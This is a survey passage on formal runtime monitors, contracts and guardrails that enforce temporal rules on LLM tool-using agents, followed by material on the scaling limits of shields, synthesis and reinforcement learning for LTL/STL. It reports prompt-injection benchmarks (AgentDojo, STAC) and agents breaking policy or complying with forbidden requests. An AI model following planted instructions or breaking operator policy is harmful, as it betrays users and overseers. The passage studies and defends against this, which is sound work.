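Tool names and arguments are easy to label exactly, but free text is not. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a language model to turn the task and some tool outputs into propositions, and a deterministic program then checks the order of calls. In experiments in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), language models labelled individual propositions very accurately, which supports this split. *AgentLTL* (2026) has people write rules directly in terms of tool names and arguments, which avoids translating them from English.

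### What replaces the margin

Most systems for tool-using agents use true-or-false logic because a robustness score would add little to the verdict. A refund issued one step too early is as serious a violation as one issued ten steps too early. Numbers still appear in individual rules, such as a refund limit, a maximum of two transfers, or a requirement that the user consented within the last 24 hours.

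*Confidence over Time* (2026) is an exception. It treats a model's confidence at each reasoning step as a signal and calculates the signal's STL robustness. This measures how sure the model is, but doesn't indicate whether a refund breaks the policy.

Probability is a more general replacement. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a run will stay safe. A developer chooses predicates, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of their values becomes a state. ProbGuard counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and turns the counts into the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. It adds one to the count of every transition the developer considers possible, so that those missing from the data don't get a probability of zero.

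Suppose the stove is on and the agent must not stay out of the kitchen too long. At each step in the kitchen, it finishes safely with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.3 and leaves with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays away too long. The chances of remaining safe, x from inside the kitchen and y from outside, satisfy

$$x = 0.5 + 0.3x + 0.2y, \qquad y = 0.6x$$

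which gives x ≈ 0.86 and y ≈ 0.52. If the monitor intervenes whenever the chance is below 0.9, it acts while the agent is still in the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.7 it waits until the agent has left, and with 0.5 it does nothing until the violation has happened.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. They learned each chain from 30 runs. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

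| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most violations, but largely by keeping the agent from finishing its tasks. About 87% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. Warning the agent led to fewer violations and more completed tasks than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5. However, a warning only adds text to the prompt, so the model can still take the unsafe action.

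A second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that isn't a language model, and compared the monitor with REDriver, which uses robustness instead of probabilities. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues argue that thresholds are easier to set for probabilities, because robustness mixes speeds with distances. With a threshold of 0.3, their monitor raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before each violation. A threshold of 0.7 gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but also an alarm in every safe scenario. At its most cautious setting, REDriver warned earlier than the probability monitor at 0.3 in three of the seven scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so the comparison doesn't show whether probability or robustness is the better measure.

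The paper also includes a statistical guarantee that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. None of the tested monitors had this guarantee, which would have required at least 530 runs for the household tasks and 185 for driving. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen predicates capture everything about the past that affects the future.

### Checking a call as the model writes it

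Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which enforces rules with variables. A developer writes that one call must come before or after another, and the program translates this into first-order logic. For the refund rule, the translation is in substance

$$\forall t:\ \text{refund}(o)\ \text{at}\ t \;\rightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t:\ \text{check at}\ t'\ \text{returned owner}(o)$$

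For each proposed call, a solver checks whether the log, with that call added, could still be continued to satisfy every rule. In the log above, order 31 belongs to customer 8, so the refund passes. If the agent then asked to refund one of customer 9's orders, no later action could repair the violation, so the program would discard the call. The log may not show who owns an order, so the tools' developers supply functions that look this up in the database.

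With an open-weight model, Agent-C discards the rejected words and has the model continue from just before them. Commercial providers don't give the access this requires, so Agent-C asks their models for a whole new call. If the allowed attempts run out, the model receives an error message.

The main tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Task success here means completing the task without breaking the policy:

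| Model and setting | Obeyed the policy, no guardrail | Task success, no guardrail | Task success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

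Agents with Agent-C obeyed the policy in every run, and also in 34 further scenarios in which the user tried to obtain something forbidden. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29% of the shop scenarios and 12% of the airline ones. The soundness proof predicts these perfect scores, and zero harm follows automatically because Kamath and colleagues count a run as harmful only if it also breaks the policy. Task success is more informative because it shows that the rules didn't stop the agents from working, although part of the gain arises because tasks completed by breaking a rule don't count as successes.

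The guardrail added a moderate delay. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without a guardrail and 494 with a language model as judge.

The proof is weaker for rules about what must happen after a call. If a rule requires every opened file to be closed later, the solver accepts a call that opens a file because a later call could still close it. The model may then end the conversation without closing the file. Agent-C records this as an error but can't make the model close the file.

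A rule can also be looser than the policy behind it. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues call the rule printed in their paper a faithful translation, but it checks whether the payment method is a gift card without checking whether the customer already had the card.

### Contracts for an agent and its surroundings

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. For instance, if the policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must issue refunds only within the authorised limit. When something goes wrong, the log then shows whether the assumption or the guarantee failed.

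The ContrAgent system turns both parts into automata. Counters outside the automata track amounts and numbers of calls, so the work per call doesn't grow with the length of the log. If the limit is $42 and the agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call and returns a short explanation, which can include the step the agent should take first. The same automata can also check finished logs.

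On SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service fields, each task is one that the procedures either permit or forbid. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 tasks per field:

| Method | Completed permitted tasks | Blocked forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
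| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The rules kept their effect with a weaker model. Prompting then blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

The rules left out some of the procedures' requirements. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs that had broken the procedures, the automata caught about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential label raised the detection rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so nearly all the misses came from requirements missing from the rules. The automata caught 55% of the unsafe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test.

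They also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails or other tool outputs tries to redirect the agent. Rules written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attack success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, the rules used the benchmark's reference solutions to determine which recipients were legitimate, and a real deployment has no reference solutions. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no harmful tool call, so monitoring tool calls could not have stopped them.

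A single strict rule can also greatly lower the scores. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 succeeded on all four attempts at between 25% and 60% of tasks, depending on the field. When success also required no violations, the figure was zero in every field. Nearly all the runs with violations broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

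### What recorded logs leave out

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) asked how well general rules would work on existing benchmarks. They wrote five rules in a temporal logic with variables and time limits. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out, or operating a device.

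One replayed log contains a search, a read, a confirmation of deletion and a deletion. The program ignores the search and the read, and labels the confirmation *approval* and the deletion *destructive*. The approval comes before the destructive call, so the rule holds. In another log, data leaves the system without any approval, and the monitor reports a violation.

The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark in which each attack combines several tool calls that look harmless individually. Four monitoring programs, one of them formally verified, agreed on every STAC verdict, so the errors don't come from evaluating the formulas.

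But the rules also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, and so cannot approve later actions. Because the logs contain no approvals, the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment, which a list of keywords could do just as well. In τ-bench, where the user keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain a permission before the agent changes anything.

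A rule that uses more of the log does better. For banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the payment rule with one that flags only transfers to payees who hadn't appeared earlier in the account data. False alarms fell from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. Across all models, the change removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs and added none, because the new rule is strictly narrower.

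None of the benchmarks the researchers studied for attacks or unsafe behaviour records real times, so they tested rules with time limits only on logs they had written themselves. In one example, an agent may send data 12 hours after the user consents but not 48 hours after. The example shows that the logic can express such a rule, but it doesn't measure how often agents break it.

The choice of rules matters more than the choice of monitor. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 safe and unsafe agent runs, the five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe runs and 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent, with rules based on R-Judge's list of risks, caught 87% of the unsafe runs, and 97% of its alarms were correct.

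### What a formal guarantee covers

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that blocking calls prevents violations under four conditions:

1. Every action that matters passes through a point where the program can hold it.
2. The program handles actions one at a time, so that it checks each against what has really happened.
3. It rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really stops the action.

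The guarantee therefore doesn't cover effects outside the log, such as those of a tool the program doesn't control or of a remote agent's internal steps. Agent-C's proof is similarly limited because it assumes no other program changes the tools' data during the run.

The log must also contain enough information to determine whether the agent followed the rule. In one of Ferrando's tests, an agent needed approval for an incident before sending a report about it. With complete records, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the labels that linked approvals to incidents, one unsafe report got through. When the monitor received no approvals, it blocked both safe reports. Kekatos and colleagues add that the recorded history must be trustworthy, because some of it comes from outside sources.

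Rules about order don't cover the meaning of text. An agent can check a customer's identity, issue a correct refund and then give harmful advice without breaking the refund rule. For this reason, Ferrando's system lets developers combine different kinds of monitor. In a test with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe, a temporal monitor and a monitor that checked reports' destinations and contents each let two unsafe requests through. Together they blocked all six unsafe requests and no safe ones. Ferrando designed the test to require both monitors. The content monitor only compared destinations with a list and searched for one fixed phrase, so neither monitor had to judge what a text meant.

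Enforcing a complete set of rules doesn't ensure that an agent finishes its work. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study on τ-bench in which a guardrail stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation. Agent-C did far better on tasks from the same benchmark, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the rules and on what the agent can do after a refusal. The survey notes that the 5% figure comes from a single, unreplicated study.

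## What limits scale

Checking one recorded run against a formula takes little computation, however large the policy is. The number of test runs needed to bound a policy's failure rate doesn't depend on how many states the system has. If a policy satisfies its formula in all of 300 independent test runs, its failure rate under those conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence.

Guaranteeing a property for every run takes far more computation than checking a single run. A robot that chooses among five moves at each step can act in about 10⁷⁰ different ways over 100 steps, so a program can't check them one by one. It has to group them by whatever matters for the rest of the run, such as the robot's position, the automaton's state and the time left, and the number of combinations multiplies with each factor. This growth limits shields, planners and verification tools. A training algorithm doesn't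 have to cover every case, but the number of trials it needs is a related problem.

### Longer formulas

The automaton for the running example has three states. A formula that requires visits to k places in any order needs 2ᵏ states, one for each set of places already visited, so ten places need 1,024.

The worst case is much steeper. Suppose a robot handles parcels with n-bit codes. At the end of its shift someone reads out a code, and the run satisfies the formula if a parcel with that code has passed. LTL can express this by comparing the codes bit by bit, in a formula whose length grows roughly with n². Until the question comes, a deterministic automaton has to record which of the 2ⁿ codes have appeared, and it needs a separate state for every possible set of codes:

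$$2^{2^n}$$

There are 32 five-bit codes and about 4.3 billion sets of them. A nondeterministic automaton needs far fewer states, because it can guess which parcel will matter and store only that code. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) gives translations from LTL whose size is singly exponential for nondeterministic automata and doubly exponential for deterministic Rabin and limit-deterministic Büchi automata. These sizes are asymptotically optimal.

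This growth is a much smaller problem for a monitor than for a shield that lists every state in advance. A monitor for the parcel rule needs only 32 bits of memory, one for each code, and updates them as parcels pass. The shield has to handle all 4.3 billion settings of those bits.

Reactive synthesis has the same difficulty. It builds a controller that satisfies a formula whatever its surroundings do, and building a shield is a restricted form of this task. For full LTL, deciding whether such a controller exists is 2EXPTIME-complete, according to *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024), so every algorithm needs doubly exponential time on some formulas. This limit is proved without relying on any conjecture, and neither faster computers nor better AI can remove it. *NeuroSynt* (2024) adds that the problem is undecidable for distributed systems, in which several controllers must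 cooperate with limited information, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every such case.

Most formulas that people write are much easier than the worst case. The 2025 synthesis competition gave each tool an hour and 160 GB of memory per formula, and the winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of 1,586. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that outperformed such tools by having large reasoning models write the controller as a hardware design. A model checker tests each design, rejects it if it fails, and returns a counterexample. This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the hardest formulas.

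Tools for finite-trace LTL are improving too. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) reports better results than four leading tools on 3,380 problems, although 3,200 were randomly generated and may not resemble real requirements. Another option is to restrict the logic to a fragment such as GR(1), where a program can find the controller by repeatedly updating a set of game states, much as in constructing a shield.

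### More states and dimensions

Even a short formula becomes expensive when the world around the robot is large. Take a robot on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with the three-state automaton and people who can stand in any cell:

| What the model includes | Combined states |
|---|---|
| The robot's cell | 400 |
| Also the automaton's state | 1,200 |
| Also one moving person | 480,000 |
| Also a second person | 192 million |
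| Also a third person | 76.8 billion |

The automaton multiplies the number of states by three, and each person multiplies it by 400. A shield that stored a single bit for each state would need about 10 GB for three people and 4 TB for four. The designer can reduce this by tracking people only when they are within two cells of the robot. Each person then has 25 possible positions or is absent, so the total for three people falls to about 21 million states. But the shield is then safe only if nobody further away can reach the robot before it has time to react.

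Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is one standard method for continuous systems. It treats control as a game against the worst possible disturbance and calculates whether the system can stay safe from each point on a grid of states. Manganaris and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, a position in the plane needs 10⁴ points, a six-dimensional state needs 10¹², and the 12-dimensional state of a quadcopter needs 10²⁴. Halving the grid spacing for the quadcopter multiplies the number of points by 4,096.

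That growth comes from the grid, so a method without a grid can avoid it. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the same calculation, either from simulated experience or from the equation that the exact solution must satisfy. The networks handle more dimensions, but they could mislabel an unsafe state as safe, so a safety guarantee needs a separate proof.

Set propagation, which also avoids the grid, starts with a set of possible initial states and calculates a set certain to contain every state the system could reach next. These sets can grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose the true set is a square that rotates by 45° at each step, and the program encloses each result in an upright square before calculating the next step. Each enclosure is √2 times as wide as the last, so after ten steps it is 32 times too wide, although the true set hasn't grown. More flexible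 shapes reduce this error, but Manganaris and colleagues find that researchers have mostly demonstrated these methods on small simulated systems, such as quadcopters and simplified cars.

### Longer horizons

Storing the last k positions, as in the earlier 16-cell example, gives up to nᵏ combined states on a map of n cells. Ten positions on the 400-cell grid give about 10²⁶ combinations, though most are physically impossible. Storing the current time instead of past positions avoids this exponential growth, because it multiplies the number of states only by the length of the run. A run of 1,000 steps on the same grid gives 400,000 combinations.

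A planner that knows how the robot moves can search for a whole trajectory at once, often by mixed-integer programming. It treats the robot's positions as continuous variables and adds a binary variable z for each predicate at each step:

$$h(x_t) \ge -M(1-z_t)$$

Here M is a large constant. If z is 1, the predicate must hold at step t, and if z is 0, the constraint has no effect. "Eventually at the goal" requires at least one of the goal's binary variables to be 1. To stay out of a rectangular area, the robot must be left of it, right of it, above it or below it, which takes four binary variables per step. Ten such areas over 1,000 steps need 40,000 binary variables.

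The number of binary variables grows in proportion to the steps and predicates, but the number of ways to set them grows exponentially. Solvers rule out most settings without trying them, although no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The number of binary variables also depends on the encoding. A predicate that must hold at every step needs none, and Kurtz and Lin published an encoding for STL in 2022 that uses fewer of them.

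### How many trials a learner needs

A learner that doesn't know its environment has to gather data, and for some formulas no fixed amount is enough. Suppose a robot stands at a closed door with two levers. Most pulls do nothing, but each pull of the first lever opens the door with probability p, and each pull of the second jams it permanently with the same probability. The robot satisfies the formula "eventually open" with probability 1 if it always pulls the first lever and with probability 0 if it always pulls the second.

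Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use an environment of this form. Until one of the levers has done something, the robot can only guess which is which. If it is to learn a good policy with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

pulls. For δ = 5%, that is 22 pulls if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The robot doesn't know p, so no number of pulls is enough in every environment.

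The usual standard for such guarantees is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After a limited number of samples, the policy's satisfaction probability must be within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit may depend on the numbers of states and actions but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula can be learned to this standard in every environment if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. Neither "eventually open" nor "never jammed" meets this condition. A simulator that can start from any state doesn't help, because it doesn't make the rare event more likely.

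A deadline makes a PAC guarantee possible. If the robot has only ten pulls and p is 0.001, the best policy opens the door in about 1% of runs and the worst in none, so every policy is within five percentage points of the best. If p is large enough for the choice of lever to matter within ten pulls, the levers also work often enough in training for the robot to tell them apart. In discrete time, every STL formula with finite windows has a fixed horizon, so the running example can have this guarantee.

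Such a guarantee can still be unaffordable. For a horizon of H steps, Yang and colleagues derive an upper bound that contains the term

$$\frac{|S|^2\,|A|\,H^4}{\varepsilon}$$

where |S| counts the states of the product with the automaton and |A| the actions. With the 1,200 product states of the empty grid, five actions, 100 steps and an error of 0.05, this term is about 10¹⁶. Since it is an upper bound, a learner may need far fewer samples, but a designer can't rely on that in advance. The number of automaton states enters the bound too, so in the worst case the bound is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

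Extra knowledge about the environment can restore a guarantee for formulas without a deadline. Earlier work assumed that the learner knows which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability of any possible transition. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use the recurrence time T instead. A run in a finite MDP under a fixed policy eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the number of steps after which the run has, with high probability, visited every state of such a group twice. From then on, the recorded run shows how it will behave forever. Given T, their algorithm needs a number of samples that grows roughly with

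$$\frac{|S|^3\,|A|\,T^3}{\varepsilon^4}$$

They tested it on a grid where an agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, T was 19, and ε was 0.05. Their formula requires 71 million samples of each action in each state, or up to 3.4 billion in total, and training took about 40 minutes. The theorem then guarantees a satisfaction probability within 6ε, or 30 percentage points, of the best. Every policy they observed was optimal, so the required number of samples was probably much too high.

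The designer also has to know the value of T, which Perez and colleagues show how to bound using the smallest transition probability. For 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps, although the true value in their example was 19.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't need to know the smallest transition probability, but in exchange has no known stopping point. At stage k, the algorithm assumes that this probability is 1/2ᵏ, and it tightens the permitted error and failure probability in the same way. At some stage the assumed value falls below the true one, and the usual guarantee applies from then on. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, the algorithm fails at only finitely many stages, and eventually every policy it produces is optimal.

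The user can't tell when this has happened. For ten states, two actions and transition probabilities in tenths, the paper's worst-case bound for this point is about stage 193. On nine benchmarks, the policies reached their final success rates at a median of stage 2. In the paper's most detailed example, however, the algorithm's own bounds on the success rate only began to converge at around stage 16, so a user who stopped at stage 2 would have had a good policy but no proof that it was good.

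### Two recent attempts at larger STL tasks

Some researchers leave such guarantees aside and try to make training work on harder tasks. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) chooses in advance when to reach each goal. Suppose a robot has to visit regions A and B, each at some point in the first 160 steps. The early steps are hard to reward because the formula doesn't fix which region comes first. If the program chooses step 35 for A and step 120 for B, the robot has a sequence of timed goals and can earn rewards for approaching each one. The robot needs to remember only the time, its progress and a few flags.

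The program still has to find suitable times. Two visits within 160 steps allow about 26,000 combinations, and five visits within 100 steps allow about 10¹⁰. During training, the program uses a mix of random sets of times, the best sets from earlier rounds, and sets that a second network, the critic, predicts will do well. Before a test run, the critic picks one set of times, and the policy follows it.

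Meng and colleagues tested ten formulas on each of five simulated systems. Each run lasted 100 steps, or 200 for the four-legged robot. The alternatives included storing the history, keeping flags for parts of the formula, using a recurrent network, and following the gradient of robustness.

| System | Dimensions of the state | Success with TGPO | Success with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
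| Point moving in a plane | 2 | 87.5% | 84.1% for the best, which stored the history |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 86.5% | Below 10% for most |
| Four-legged robot | 29 | 61.6% | Below 10% for most |

The comparison favours the alternatives, because they had ten attempts from each starting point, with only the best counted, while TGPO had one. Horizon and dimension were separate difficulties. On the two-dimensional system, TGPO kept a high success rate at up to 1,000 steps, while the success rates of the methods based on history, flags or a recurrent network fell sharply. Two methods that optimise whole trajectories also worked on the longer runs, but they did badly on the more complex robots.

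Most of the gain came from frequent feedback. On the two-dimensional system, TGPO's success rate was 11.7% with robustness as the only reward, compared with 89.0% for the full method. However, when the robot has to stay in a region, the program records success if the robot is there at the first and last steps of the window, so a robot that left in between would still earn the extra reward for progress. Only the other rewards, such as the final robustness score, discourage leaving.

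The method as tested excludes "or" and any "eventually" inside an "always", although the paper describes its tasks as general STL. The second restriction matters for patrols and recharging. "Always reach the charger within ten steps" would need a separate time variable for every step of the "always", so long horizons would again be hard to handle. The experiments used at most five time variables. Training is also not guaranteed to find the best policy.

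In September 2026, Jagabathula and colleagues proposed a method for all of STL. It trains a robot to stay inside a tube, their name for the moving region that a separate program derives from the formula. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at each step is proportional to

$$r(t) - \lVert x_t - c(t)\rVert$$

This is positive inside the tube and largest at its centre. The reward is equally simple for any formula.

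| Task | Length | Time to find the tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot visits two regions and avoids two obstacles | 35 s | About 1 minute | About 1 hour |
| Cart swings up a pole, balances it and visits two regions | 20 s | About 25 s | About 15 minutes |
| Spacecraft passes through one of two regions, then reaches a third | 15 s | 0.91 s | About 15 minutes |

Jagabathula and colleagues compare their method's features with those of seven others but report no success rates, so these examples show that the method can work, but not how often. The method also moves the logical difficulty into the search for the tube, which has to settle the timing and choose between alternatives before training begins. The policy therefore has no other route if the chosen one is later blocked.

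A robot with limited motors may also be unable to stay inside a valid tube. In the cart task, the cart briefly left its tube. The reward for box-shaped tubes may allow this, because it adds the margins across dimensions. A cart that is 0.3 outside the tube in one dimension and has a margin of 1 in another still gets a positive reward if the two have equal weight. Jagabathula and colleagues leave hard safety guarantees to future work.

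### Expressiveness, guarantees and system size

Both methods fit a pattern that Manganaris and colleagues find across the verification of learned robot policies: methods that support more kinds of formula usually need stronger assumptions or handle smaller systems.

| Approach | Formulas it supports | Main limit on size | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete model of the system | All of LTL and more | The number of states multiplies | Every run of the model |
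| Reachability analysis | Mostly "reach this and avoid that" | Grid size or growing error | Every run of the model, if the calculated sets are valid |
| Certificate functions | Staying in a safe region or settling at a target | Proving the certificate valid everywhere | Every run, if the certificate is valid |
| Runtime monitoring | Any formula the monitor can evaluate | Computing time per step | A verdict on the current run only |

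A certificate function assigns a number to each state, and the way that number changes as the system runs proves a property. One example is a barrier function, whose value can never cross zero. Researchers can train a neural network to be the certificate function for a fairly large system, but training tests the required conditions only at sampled states. A solver has to check the remaining states before the certificate proves anything.

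This pattern describes current methods and isn't a theorem. Reachability tools, for example, used to handle little beyond reaching and avoiding regions. Manganaris and colleagues describe work from 2023 that extended these tools to STL. The method builds a network that maps each initial state to the robustness of the resulting run, then uses existing tools to check whether any initial state gives a negative value. However, better engineering alone can't overcome the impossibility result for formulas without a deadline, which requires either more knowledge of the environment or a weaker guarantee.

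A designer can also use different methods for different parts of the formula. In the running example, a shield could enforce only "always clear", which needs no memory of the past, while training handles "eventually at the goal" and a monitor checks both.
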